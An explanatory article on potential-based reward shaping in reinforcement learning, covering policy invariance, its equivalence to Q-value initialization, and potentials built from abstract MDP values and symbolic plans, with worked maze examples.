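# Shaping potentials from state abstractions, symbolic plans and the values of abstract MDPs

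## What is a shaping potential, and what is an abstraction of a task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many tasks give a reward only at the end. For example, a robot may be rewarded for reaching its charging station but not for any of the hundreds of moves before that. Reward shaping adds extra rewards along the way so that the agent can start learning earlier. In potential-based shaping, these extra rewards are calculated from a potential, which assigns each state of the task a number estimating how promising that state is.

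One way to choose a potential's values is to write a simplified version of the task (an abstraction), solve it, and take the values from the solution. The abstraction can be a map that shows rooms instead of exact positions, or a set of facts and actions in a planning language. Potentials and abstractions both have exact definitions, which a small maze can illustrate.

### A maze and a learner

The maze has sixteen cells, divided into four two-by-two rooms. Rooms A, B and C are in a row from left to right, and room D is above B. One doorway joins A to B and another joins B to C, both in the bottom row of cells. D opens only onto the upper left cell of B, so it is a dead end. The agent starts in the upper left cell of A. The goal is the upper right cell of C, seven moves away by the shortest route. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it in place.

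A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical form of such a task. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability of each next state s' given s and a, a reward for each move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In the maze, the states are the cells, the reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move, and γ is 0.9. The full problem in which the agent acts and learns is called the ground MDP.

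A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return G of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. V* and Q* are the values under the best policy. In the maze, a cell that is d moves from the goal has V* = 0.9^(d−1), which is 1 beside the goal and about 0.53 at the start.

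The agent does not have these values and must estimate them. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action, and after each move corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a' available in s', and the learning rate α scales each correction. SARSA, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the entry for the action the agent actually takes next. Both usually use an ε-greedy policy, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest entry.

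Suppose every entry in the table starts at zero. The entries stay at zero until the agent first reaches the goal, and that first success raises only the entry for the last move. If the agent keeps repeating the same shortest route, each further success extends the change one move earlier, and the estimate at the start cell first changes in the seventh episode. Grzes and Kudenko (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, name this slow backward spread as one of two problems with rewards that come only at a goal. The other is that it is hard to decide which of the earlier moves deserved the credit.

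### From bonuses to potentials

An obvious remedy is to give a bonus for any move that looks like progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) at first rewarded their agent for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and the bonus rewarded this circling.

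The slides take their title from the paper that solved this problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proposed that the bonus for a move from s to s' should be a difference of potentials:

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent then learns from r + F instead of r. Klassen illustrates the effect with a row of states, no discounting, a reward of −1 per move and a reward of 100 for reaching the right-hand end. If each move to the right earns a bonus of 3, a step right followed by a step left earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1. The agent can repeat this forever, so it does better by moving back and forth than by finishing. If the potential instead rises by 3 from each state to the next, a step right still earns the extra 3 but a step left loses 3, so the round trip earns −2, as it did before shaping.

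The general argument is short. Take any run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted shaping rewards of its first T moves. The first move contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second contributes γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)], whose second part cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first move. The same happens at every later step, and the sum collapses to its two ends:

Σ γ^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

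If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain in *Calculus on MDPs*. The shaped return over an infinite run is therefore G − Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same, which is called policy invariance. For this to hold in runs that end after finitely many moves, a further condition is needed, usually that the potential is zero in the final state. Jenner and colleagues develop an analogy with physics, where the work done against gravity depends only on the heights at the two ends of a path.

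Since the argument works from any starting state, it also shows that shaping changes every V^π(s) to V^π(s) − Φ(s) and every Q^π(s, a) to Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s). The optimal values likewise become V* − Φ and Q* − Φ. Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, so the action with the highest Q* also has the highest Q* − Φ. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) conclude from this that a policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount before and after shaping, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. The notes also credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, before the 1999 paper.

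Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added reward that is not a difference of potentials may produce suboptimal policies unless the designer can assume something more about the MDP. Jenner and colleagues show that a little knowledge of the environment, such as that certain moves are impossible, often does not make other kinds of bonus safe. Potentials remain the only safe form as long as the known restrictions still allow for separate actions wherever a state has two possible successors.

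### What the best potential would be

Policy invariance holds for every bounded potential, including a random one. But it does not limit how long learning takes, so the choice of Φ matters a great deal in practice.

The ideal potential is Φ = V*. The shaped optimal values V* − Φ are then zero everywhere, the best action in each state has a shaped value of zero, and every worse action has a negative one. For example, V* is 0.656 in the cell of A beside the doorway to B. Stepping through the doorway leads to a cell with V* = 0.729, so the shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0. Stepping back to the left leads to a cell with V* = 0.590, so the shaping reward is about −0.125. The agent can therefore tell good moves from bad ones by the immediate reward alone, without waiting for value estimates to propagate back from the goal.

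Anyone who has V* has already solved the maze, so Klassen's practical advice is to approximate it. Ng, Harada and Russell did this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners and a reward of −1 per step. Moves went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random one otherwise. Their potential was minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for the random moves. They also tried half that potential, and reported that potentials of this kind substantially reduced learning time.

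### A potential as a first guess

For a learner that keeps its estimates in a table, shaping with a potential has the same effect as adding that potential to the initial estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows this by comparing two Q-learners that go through the same experience. One receives shaping rewards and starts from some table Q₀(s, a), while the other receives no shaping rewards and starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Every update changes both tables by the same amount.

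One update in the maze shows why. Let s be the cell of A beside the doorway and s' the cell on the other side, with Φ(s) = 0.5 and Φ(s') = 0.7. Let α be 0.1 and let Q₀ be zero everywhere. The agent steps right, from s to s', and receives no reward from the maze.

| | Learner with shaping | Learner with raised start |
|---|---|---|
| Q(s, right) before the move | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best entry at s' | 0 | 0.7 |
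| Reward, including any shaping | 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13 | 0 |
| Error term in the brackets | 0.13 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.13 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13 |
| Q(s, right) after the move | 0.013 | 0.513 |

The two entries differ by Φ(s) = 0.5 both before and after the move. Wiewiora's proof repeats this step by induction. If the two tables have changed equally so far, their next error terms are also equal. The result also holds for SARSA. The two tables lead to the same behaviour too, because ε-greedy and most other common policies depend only on the differences between a state's entries, and adding Φ(s) to all of them doesn't change those differences.

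*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the conditions for this equivalence as unrealistically strict, since both learners must see the same sequence of samples. That seems too harsh for a table and a fixed potential, because two learners with the same history choose their next action with the same probabilities, so their experiences have the same distribution throughout the run. The equivalence is less useful in other settings. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it fails for potentials that change during learning, and that starting values are hard to set when a neural network replaces the table.

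A potential is a first guess at the value function, and the learner has to correct its errors through experience. This can be slow. Suppose the potential gives the same high number c to all four cells of the dead-end room D. In the raised-start version, the first update for any move within D changes its entry from c to c + 0.1 × (0.9c − c), which is 0.99c. Each update removes one per cent of the error, so halving it takes roughly seventy updates of every move in the room. Guesses can also be too low. Wiewiora cites earlier work in which a learner with starting values below the optimal ones may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first find the goal, while optimistic starting values keep that time polynomial if the environment is deterministic. He concludes that potentials should be chosen as carefully as starting values.

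Even with the ideal potential, Φ = V*, learning speed depends on the initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko used this potential on a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the initial Q-values. When these were all 1 or all −1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 training steps. Because shaping is equivalent to adding Φ to the initial Q-values, a start at 1 amounts to a start at V* + 1, and the agent must try every action, possibly many times, before the excess wears off. With a start at −1, any action the agent happens to try early gets a higher value than the untried ones, whether or not it is a good action. A start at zero converged fast but took many more steps to settle, since untried actions and the best action both had a value of zero. Lowering the initial Q-values to −0.01 broke that tie.

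### Making the task smaller

*Hierarchical State Abstraction Based on Structural Information Principles* (2023) defines a state abstraction as a function f that assigns each ground state s to an abstract state z = f(s). There are usually far fewer abstract states than ground states. In the maze, f can assign each cell to its room, which reduces sixteen states to four. The reduction is greater in larger tasks. Grzes and Kudenko tested their method in a maze of 13 by 18 cells where the agent should pick up six flags before going to the goal. A ground state there is a position together with the set of flags collected so far, so there are up to 14,976 ground states. Their abstraction keeps the set of flags but replaces the position with one of seven rooms and halls, which leaves 448 abstract states.

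An abstract MDP is a decision problem over the abstract states, with its own transitions and rewards. For the small maze, its states are A, B, C and D, its transitions are moves between rooms that share a doorway, and it gives a reward for entering C. Its optimal value function is the abstract value V̄. The designer writes down the whole model, so a computer can calculate V̄ by planning before the agent acts in the ground MDP.

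The abstract MDP is an approximation even when every doorway is in the right place. An agent that has just entered room B from A is two moves from room C, but one that has just entered from D is three moves away. What happens next therefore depends on how the agent entered B, so the Markov property, which held for cells, fails for rooms. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that grouping states usually produces a process that is not Markov, and that treating it as Markov can lead to poor performance. This is a serious objection to acting directly on the abstract solution, but a weaker one to using it as a potential, because the agent still learns in the ground MDP and can correct for the solution's errors there.

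The actions of the two problems need not match either. "Go from A to B" is one action in the abstract MDP and as many as three moves in the maze. An option is a sequence of ground actions that the abstract model treats as one. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition, which goes back to Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999). An option has a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. The option "go from A to B" can start in any of A's four cells, its policy is to walk to the doorway and step through, and it stops when the agent is outside A.

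Instead of listing abstract states in a table, a designer can describe them by facts. STRIPS is a planning language that works this way: each action, or operator, has preconditions that must be true before it and effects that make facts true or false. Grzes and Kudenko use two operators, which look like this in outline:

- MOVE(from, to) requires that the robot is in the first room and that the two rooms adjoin. Afterwards "robot in *to*" is true and "robot in *from*" is false.
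- TAKE(flag, room) requires that the robot and the flag are in the same room. Afterwards "flag taken" is true, and the flag is no longer in the room.

Suppose the agent has to fetch a flag from room D before it goes to the goal. A planning program can use the two operators, the list of adjoining rooms and the location of the flag to work out the sequence MOVE(A, B), MOVE(B, D), TAKE(flag, D), MOVE(D, B), MOVE(B, C). A maze with forty rooms needs a longer list of facts but the same operators.

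### Why take the potential from an abstraction

Walls make it hard to write a good potential by hand. A designer might set the potential to minus the number of grid steps to the goal, ignoring walls, as on an open grid. The upper right cell of room A then counts as four steps from the goal, and the cell below it, beside the doorway, as five. The true distances are six and five. An agent in the upper cell has to step down to leave the room, but the shaping reward for that step is 0.9 × (−5) + 4 = −0.5. To correct the potential, the designer would have to work out the true distances, which means solving the maze. The list of four rooms and three doorways takes a minute to write and records how the rooms connect, which the grid distance ignores.

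Grzes and Kudenko give much the same reason for their method, which is that people often cannot state the potential of individual states but do have high-level knowledge of the domain. In the flag maze, the designer only has to know which rooms have doors between them and which room each flag is in. Sometimes the simplified task takes very little work to write. Cipollone and colleagues note that the simulators common in robotics can often run in a simpler configuration, such as one with noiseless movement, and that one simplified model can serve many tasks in the same environment.

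## How does the value function of a coarse model become a potential?

The designer first chooses the mapping f, then writes down or estimates the transitions and rewards of the abstract MDP, and has a computer solve it. Every ground state takes the abstract value of its group as its potential:

Φ(s) = V̄(f(s))

The agent then learns in the ground MDP, with γΦ(s') − Φ(s) added to the reward of each move.

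A corridor can illustrate these steps with numbers. It has three ten-cell rooms in a row, A, B and C, and a goal just beyond C. The agent starts in the first cell of A, thirty moves from the goal. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and no other move gives a reward. The ground discount γ is 0.99.

### Building and solving the abstract model

In the corridor, f assigns each cell to its room and gives the goal an abstract state of its own. Without a separate goal state, shaping can penalize the agent for entering the room that contains the goal. In the sixteen-cell maze, the goal was one of the cells of room C. Suppose the abstract MDP for that maze gives a reward of 1 for entering C and ends there. The agent can receive no reward after the end, so V̄ is 0 in C, while it is 1 in B. An agent that walks from B into C then receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. Cipollone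 and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the abstract goal states cover all the ground goal states and no other ground states.

The size of the abstract states is a compromise between detail and computation. Burden and Kudenko (2020) point out in *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning* that a detailed abstract MDP gives very useful shaping rewards but can take too much computation to solve.

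The transitions are easiest to obtain if the designer assumes that options never fail, as Grzes and Kudenko do in their flag maze. The designer then has no probabilities to estimate and only has to list which abstract states can follow which. For the corridor, the list has moves in both directions between A and B and between B and C, and a move from C to the goal with a reward of 1.

Value iteration then solves the model. It sets all values to zero and repeatedly recalculates each one from its neighbours:

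V̄(z) ← max [R̄(z, z') + γ̄V̄(z')]

The maximum runs over the abstract states z' that can follow z, R̄ is the abstract reward and γ̄ is the discount of the abstract MDP, here 0.9. The first sweep gives C a value of 1, because moving from C to the goal gives a reward of 1, and leaves A and B at 0. The second sweep gives B 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The third gives A 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the fourth changes nothing. The goal keeps its value of 0. Rewards spread backwards as they do in Q-learning, but the agent doesn't have to move through the corridor.

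### Estimating the model from experience

A designer may know the rooms but not how reliably the agent moves between them. Marthi's *Automatic Shaping and Decomposition of Reward Functions* (2007) presents a way to learn a shaped reward from a state abstraction and a set of options. Burden's *Automating Abstraction For Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2020) describes the procedure step by step. The designer has to supply both the state abstraction f and the options, because Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) deliberately defined options independently of any particular state abstraction. If no options are available, single ground actions can replace them.

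Before the main learning begins, the agent picks an option at random, follows it until it terminates, and picks another. Each time, it records the option, the abstract states where it started and ended, and the total reward along the way. Running averages of these records estimate the abstract transition probabilities P̄ and rewards R̄. After a fixed number of steps, the agent stops sampling, and the estimates form the abstract MDP.

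Suppose the agent tries "go from B to C" fifty times and ends up back in A on four of them. The estimated probabilities are 0.92 for C and 0.08 for A. Value iteration now averages over the possible outcomes of each option o before it takes the maximum:

V̄(z) ← max [R̄(z, o) + γ̄ Σ P̄(z' | z, o)V̄(z')]

If the other options are reliable, V̄ falls from 0.9 to about 0.885 in B and from 0.81 to about 0.797 in A. Assuming that options never fail would have caused little error here. It would matter more if one of two routes failed often, since the deterministic model might then rank the routes in the wrong order.

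Options also help with sampling because they let the agent reach the goal sooner. Until some run reaches the goal, every estimated reward is zero and the potential is flat. Starting in A, an agent that chooses at random among options leading to a neighbouring room or to the goal needs 45 moves on average to reach the goal, compared with 930 for an agent that chooses at random between single moves to the left and right.

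The sampling phase still uses experience, and a fair comparison with an unshaped learner has to count it. Cipollone and colleagues make a similar allowance in their plots, shifting the shaped learner's curve right by the number of steps used to train the abstraction.

Marthi reports significantly faster learning with the shaped rewards. His paper also covers agents made up of several units that carry out different tasks at the same time, where each step's reward must be divided among the units. He shows by example that a good division often requires shaping the rewards first, and gives an algorithm that does both together. In his experiments, this algorithm also sped up learning significantly.

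Burden describes a further test, on the board game Othello, which he credits to another paper. The mapping f reduces a board position to three quantities:

- the learner's lead over its opponent in corner squares,
- which third of the game is being played,
- the lead on all other squares, sorted into five intervals.

A lead in the four corners can take nine values, from −4 to 4, so there are at most 9 × 3 × 5 = 135 abstract states. The two options, a random move and a greedy move, each lasted one step. Shaping greatly improved play compared with plain Q-learning. Burden objects that the mapping already contains much expert knowledge, above all that corners matter more than other squares. The result therefore supports this method combined with a well-chosen f, and it is hard to say how much of the gain came from each.

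Marthi released his work on using abstract values as potentials in an MIT technical report in February 2007. Grzes and Kudenko wrote out the formula Φ(s) = V̄(f(s)) the following year and credited him. Later papers sometimes present the idea as new. Cipollone and colleagues call this use of the abstract value "a novel contribution" and cite Marthi only as one of several authors who learn abstractions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Marthi with showing that a program can compute a potential, and describes later methods that keep recalculating it during training.

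### What the agent receives in the corridor

With abstract values of 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0, the agent receives the following rewards on its way to the goal.

| Move | Reward from the task | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within A | 0 | 0.99 × 0.81 − 0.81 | −0.0081 |
| From A into B | 0 | 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.81 | 0.081 |
| Within B | 0 | 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 | −0.009 |
| From B into C | 0 | 0.99 × 1 − 0.9 | 0.09 |
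| Within C | 0 | 0.99 × 1 − 1 | −0.01 |
| From C into the goal | 1 | 0.99 × 0 − 1 | 0 |

The agent gets nothing for reaching the goal because the potential has in effect already supplied the reward, and the last shaping reward subtracts it. Reaching the goal is still the best move from the last cell of C, because every move that stays in C gives a reward of −0.01 and a move back into B gives an even lower one.

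Without shaping, the shortest route has a return of 0.99²⁹, or about 0.747, since the reward of 1 arrives on the thirtieth move. With shaping, the return is about −0.063, which is lower by exactly 0.81, the potential of the starting cell. Shaping lowers the return of every other route from that cell to the goal by the same amount, so the shortest route remains the best.

The table also shows that every move inside a room has the same shaping reward, whether it goes towards the exit or away from it. The first and last cells of A have the same potential even though they are nine moves apart, and the potential differs by 0.09 between the last cell of A and its neighbour, the first cell of B. The agent therefore has to find its way across each room without guidance from the shaping reward.

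This is still much easier than the original task. The first informative reward is ten moves from the start instead of thirty, and the learner has to propagate its value back across only one room. The small losses inside a room also help a little. If the Q-table starts at zero, an action that has just earned −0.0081 gets a slightly lower value than one the agent has not yet tried, so the agent tends to try something else.

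### Choosing the abstract discount

Crossing a room is one step in the abstract MDP but takes the agent ten ground moves. Delaying a reward by ten ground moves multiplies its value by 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, so an abstract discount of 0.9 suits the corridor, although it looks much steeper than the ground discount of 0.99.

A designer who copies the ground discount into the abstract MDP gets a much weaker signal. In the corridor, V̄(z) is γ̄V̄(z') whenever z' is the next room towards the goal. The shaping reward for entering that room is therefore

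γV̄(z') − V̄(z) = (γ − γ̄)V̄(z')

This is zero if the two discounts are equal. The next table compares four choices. Its last column gives the discounted sum of the shaping rewards over the ten moves from the first cell of B to the first cell of C, which is γ¹⁰V̄(C) − V̄(B).

| Abstract discount | V̄ in A, B and C | Entering B | Entering C | Crossing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.980, 0.990, 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.086 |
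| 0.904 | 0.818, 0.904, 1 | 0.077 | 0.086 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.081 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.404 |

At 0.904 the potential of each room equals the true optimal value V* of its last cell, the one beside the exit, and exceeds the values of the other cells by at most 0.09. At 0.99 the potential in A is 0.98, while the true values there lie between 0.747 and 0.818. Because a potential acts like starting values, the learner has to correct this excess cell by cell. The agent can still tell forwards from backwards at a border, since the shaping reward is about -0.01 for a move that stays in A and zero for a move into B, but the difference is only about a ninth of what it is at 0.9.

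A discount of 0.5 has the opposite effect. The border rewards are large, but the learner starts in A with estimates of about a third of the true value or less, and estimates that are too low can make it settle on the first action that seems to work.

A single discount fits only if all abstract steps take about equally long. If B were thirty cells long, the right factor for crossing it would be 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. The lecture slides *Temporal Abstraction in RL* describe an MDP with options as a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions can vary in duration and the discount depends on that duration. Cipollone and colleagues calculate the value of an option similarly. For each possible duration, they discount whatever comes afterwards once for every ground move, then add up the results, weighted by the probability of each duration.

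A designer can use the same idea in value iteration by giving each abstract move its own discount factor γᵏ, where k is the number of ground moves it typically takes. This is still an approximation, because the actual number depends on where the agent entered the room.

The scale of the potential can be chosen separately. Burden and Kudenko multiply the abstract values by a constant ω, so that Φ(s) = ωV̄(f(s)). With ω = 10, the shaping reward for entering B is 0.81 instead of 0.081. Policy invariance still holds because the scaled function is also a potential, but the learner in effect starts with a value estimate of 10 in room C, where the true values are at most 1.

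Grzes and Kudenko adjust the scale of the potential by choosing the abstract MDP's goal reward and discount so that neighbouring abstract states differ in value by one. This makes the potential easier to compare with one that counts the steps of a plan. In the corridor, a goal reward of 1,000 and an abstract discount of 0.999 would give values of about 998, 999 and 1,000. But if the ground reward stayed at 1, these values would be about a thousand times too high as first guesses of the ground values. Both the differences in potential between neighbouring states and the general level of the potential therefore need to be checked against the rewards of the ground MDP.

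### Stacking abstractions

Smaller abstract states would put borders closer together, so the agent would spend less time without guidance. In the corridor, the designer could even use one abstract state per cell. But in a large building, a model that detailed may itself be hard to solve, especially if it exists only as a simulator in which an agent has to learn by trial and error.

Cipollone and colleagues therefore use a stack of models, each coarser than the one below. The ground MDP is level 0, and a mapping f₀ assigns its states to the states of level 1. A mapping f₁ assigns those to the states of level 2, and so on up to level n. Learning starts at the top, where there is no potential and the problem is small. Its optimal values then shape the learning one level down, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the ground MDP. For any level i below the top, the potential is

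Φᵢ(s) = V̄ᵢ₊₁(fᵢ(s))

where V̄ᵢ₊₁ is the optimal value function of the level above. Each level adds only the potential from the level directly above it. A second learner, which trains on the same experience without shaping rewards, supplies the values that pass down to the next level.

Suppose a wheeled robot has to travel along the corridor. The top level contains the three rooms and the goal, and its values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 guide a learner on the grid of thirty cells. When that learner finishes, it has a separate value for every cell, rising from 0.747 at the start to 1 beside the goal. These values become the potential for the robot, whose states include its exact position and speed. The robot then gets a signal each time it enters a new cell, instead of only at the doors.

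The discount has to change at each level for the same reason as before. If the robot needs about five motor commands to cross a cell, a discount of 0.998 per command matches the grid's 0.99, because 0.998⁵ is about 0.99. The reward for entering the next cell is small, about 0.008 near the goal, but the robot collects 29 of these rewards before reaching it. Cipollone and colleagues give each level its own discount.

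They build a stack of this kind for a robot that has to visit two rooms in turn, enter each one if its door is open, and talk to anyone inside. The top level represents the building as regions and the middle level as a grid. At the bottom level, the robot's position, orientation and speed are continuous, and it can accelerate, slow down, turn or start an interaction. At every level, they combine the model of movement with the same small automaton, which records how much of the task the robot has completed.

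The actions of the three levels have little in common, but the method doesn't need to translate between them. The designer only has to supply the mappings between states. The mapping from the robot to the grid returns the cell that contains the robot's position.

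## How does progress along a symbolic plan become a potential?

Solving an abstract MDP gives a value for every abstract state, including many that the agent will never enter, whereas a planning program gives only one sequence of actions from the start to the goal. Grzes and Kudenko's plan-based shaping turns such a sequence into a potential by numbering its steps. Once an agent has reached step 5, its state has a potential of 5, and the agent earns a shaping reward when it gets to step 6.

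### The flag maze and its plan

Grzes and Kudenko developed the method on the maze mentioned earlier, which has 13 by 18 cells and six flags. Walls divide it into five rooms, A to E, and two halls, A and B. Flags A to D are each in the room with the same letter, and flags E and F are both in room E. The agent starts in hall A and can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells unless a wall is in the way. It collects a flag by visiting the flag's cell. The exit is in room D, which adjoins hall A. An episode ends when the agent reaches the exit, whatever it has collected, and the agent then receives a reward proportional to the number of flags collected. No other move gives a reward.

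The position of the exit makes the task hard. An agent that wanders into room D, picks up flag D and leaves earns a sixth of the full reward after a short walk, so it can easily settle on this route. Researchers had already used similar mazes to test elaborate exploration strategies.

Each of the 448 abstract states combines the agent's area with the set of flags it holds. The designer gives the planner the operators MOVE and TAKE, a list of adjoining areas, the room each flag is in, the start (robot in hall A) and the goal (robot in room D, all six flags taken). The planner treats any fact missing from the start description as false, so this description has to be complete. Grzes and Kudenko used Graphplan, a standard planner for STRIPS problems. It outputs a list of actions that begins with MOVE(hall A, hall B), MOVE(hall B, room C) and TAKE(flag C, room C).

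The agent cannot look itself up in a list of actions, so a program converts the list into states. It starts from the initial facts, applies the effects of each action in turn, and writes down the facts that hold afterwards. Efthymiadis (2014), in *Knowledge-Based Reward Shaping with Knowledge Revision in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the resulting states for this maze:

| Flags held | Areas, with the step number of each |
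|---|---|
| None | Hall A (0), hall B (1), room C (2) |
| C | Room C (3), room E (4) |
| C, E, F | Room E (5), room C (6), hall B (7), room B (8) |
| B, C, E, F | Room B (9), hall B (10), hall A (11), room A (12) |
| A, B, C, E, F | Room A (13), hall A (14), room D (15) |
| All six | Room D (16) |

The plan has seventeen actions but sixteen steps, because this version counts taking flags E and F as one step. Hall B appears at steps 1, 7 and 10, so the agent's area alone would not show how far the agent has got through the plan.

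The potential of a ground state is the step at which its abstract state occurs:

Φ(s) = step(f(s))

Grzes and Kudenko used a discount of 0.99, so moving from step k to step k + 1 gives a shaping reward of 0.99(k + 1) − k, which falls from 0.99 at the start of the plan to 0.84 at the end. A move that stays within step k gives −0.01k. As in the corridor, the agent gets no guidance within an abstract state.

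### Matching the potential to the reward

A step counts as 1 however large the task's reward is. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2016), therefore multiply the step number by a scaling factor:

Φ(s) = ω × step(f(s)), where ω = maximum reward / number of steps in the plan

If each flag is worth 100, the maximum reward in the flag maze is 600, so a plan of sixteen steps has ω = 37.5 and its potential rises from 0 to 600. ω affects how strongly the agent favours the plan. Dividing the maximum reward by the number of steps gives every plan the same highest potential, so short and long plans can be compared fairly. If the maximum reward is unknown, Devlin and Kudenko suggest setting ω by experiment or by the designer's confidence in the plan.

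The scaled potential is still a poor estimate of V* early in the plan. If the best route through the maze takes sixty moves, the optimal value at the start is 600 × 0.99⁵⁹, or about 330, while the potential there is 0. The plan puts the states on the route in the right order, but the designer has no reason to expect their potentials to match V*.

### When the agent leaves the plan

The table contains 17 of the 448 abstract states, and the other 431 need a potential too. Even an agent that follows the plan enters one of those 431 when it picks up flag E at step 4, because it then holds C and E but not yet F.

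The simplest choice is to give every state off the plan a potential of zero. Picking up flag E would then earn a shaping reward of 0 − 4 = −4, even though the agent needs the flag. Picking up F afterwards would earn 0.99 × 5 − 0 = 4.95 and make up for the loss, but the agent learns this only if it picks up E first.

Grzes and Kudenko warn that a potential of zero off the plan can trap the agent if the next step of the plan is impossible. Suppose the agent is in hall B at step 7 and there is no doorway to room B, so every way out of the hall leads off the plan. The agent loses 7 at once if it leaves, but only 0.07 per move if it wanders around the hall. Over an endless run, the discounted small losses also add up to 7, since 0.07 / (1 − 0.99) = 7, so staying is no better in the long run. But a learner whose table starts at zero learns the loss from leaving in a single move and the loss from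 staying very slowly.

Their rule avoids this by letting the agent keep the potential it had when it left the plan. The program stores a number called *last*, which starts at 0, and an array called *Max* with an entry for every abstract state off the plan. When the agent enters a state, the program does the following:

- If f(s) is on the plan, the potential is its step number, and *last* takes the same value.
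- If f(s) is off the plan and *last* is greater than Max(f(s)), the potential is *last*, and the program stores this number in Max(f(s)).
- If f(s) is off the plan and *last* is not greater, the potential is Max(f(s)), and *last* takes that value.

Suppose an agent at step 7, in hall B with flags C, E and F, strays into hall A and comes back before entering room B. The abstract state "hall A with C, E and F" is not on the plan.

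| Move | Shaping reward with zero off the plan | Shaping reward with the *last* rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hall B to hall A | 0.99 × 0 − 7 = −7 | 0.99 × 7 − 7 = −0.07 |
| Hall A to hall B | 0.99 × 7 − 0 = 6.93 | 0.99 × 7 − 7 = −0.07 |
| Hall B to room B | 0.99 × 8 − 7 = 0.92 | 0.99 × 8 − 7 = 0.92 |

The total discounted penalty for the detour is 0.139 in both columns, because the shaping reward is a difference of potentials and the agent ends where it began. But under the *last* rule, the penalty for leaving the plan is no larger than for taking another step inside the hall, so the agent can explore elsewhere with no extra penalty and no reward.

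The array *Max* is for states that the agent can reach from different steps of the plan, such as being in room C with flags C and E. In one episode, the agent might walk past flag C, fetch E, and pick up C on the way back. In another, it might take C first, as planned, then fetch E and return without F.

| Episode | Order of flags | *last* on arrival | *Max* before | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
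| 1 | E, then C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | C, then E | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | E, then C | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Without *Max*, the potential in the third episode would fall back to 2 and could keep switching between 2 and 4 as long as the agent used both routes. Grzes and Kudenko wanted to prevent such changes because they can keep the value estimates from converging. With *Max*, the potential of a state off the plan can only rise, and never above 16, so it eventually stops changing.

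Devlin and Kudenko use a simpler version without the array, in which a state off the plan always has the potential of the last plan state the agent visited. The same ground state can then have different potentials on different visits. They class this as a dynamic potential, which needs a separate argument for policy invariance.

### Five potentials in the flag maze

Grzes and Kudenko compared five ways of shaping the agent's rewards:

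- no shaping,
- the step of the plan,
- the abstract value V̄,
- the number of flags the agent holds,
- the step of the plan plus the number of flags, which they call composed shaping.

Counting flags is the obvious potential to write by hand, because each flag is part of the goal, but it favours the nearest flag. Grzes and Kudenko compare it to giving a travelling salesman a bonus for each town he visits. He always goes to the closest town next, which can make the whole tour long. They included the composed potential because the flag count might help when the plan is wrong.

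They tested each potential with SARSA and with DynaQ. DynaQ also records where each move led and what reward it brought, and uses this learned model of the ground MDP to make extra updates from simulated moves between real ones. Each combination ran ten times for 100,000 episodes, with a learning rate α of 0.1. The probability of a random move fell steadily from 0.3 to 0.01.

The plan was correct in this part of the study, and following V̄ from the start led through the same abstract states as the plan. The two potentials therefore encoded the same best route.

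In ten runs without shaping, SARSA never learned to collect more than one flag. It quickly settled on taking flag D and going to the exit. SARSA collected all six flags only with the plan-based and composed potentials, and not in every run. The abstract values did worse than both the plan and less informed methods.

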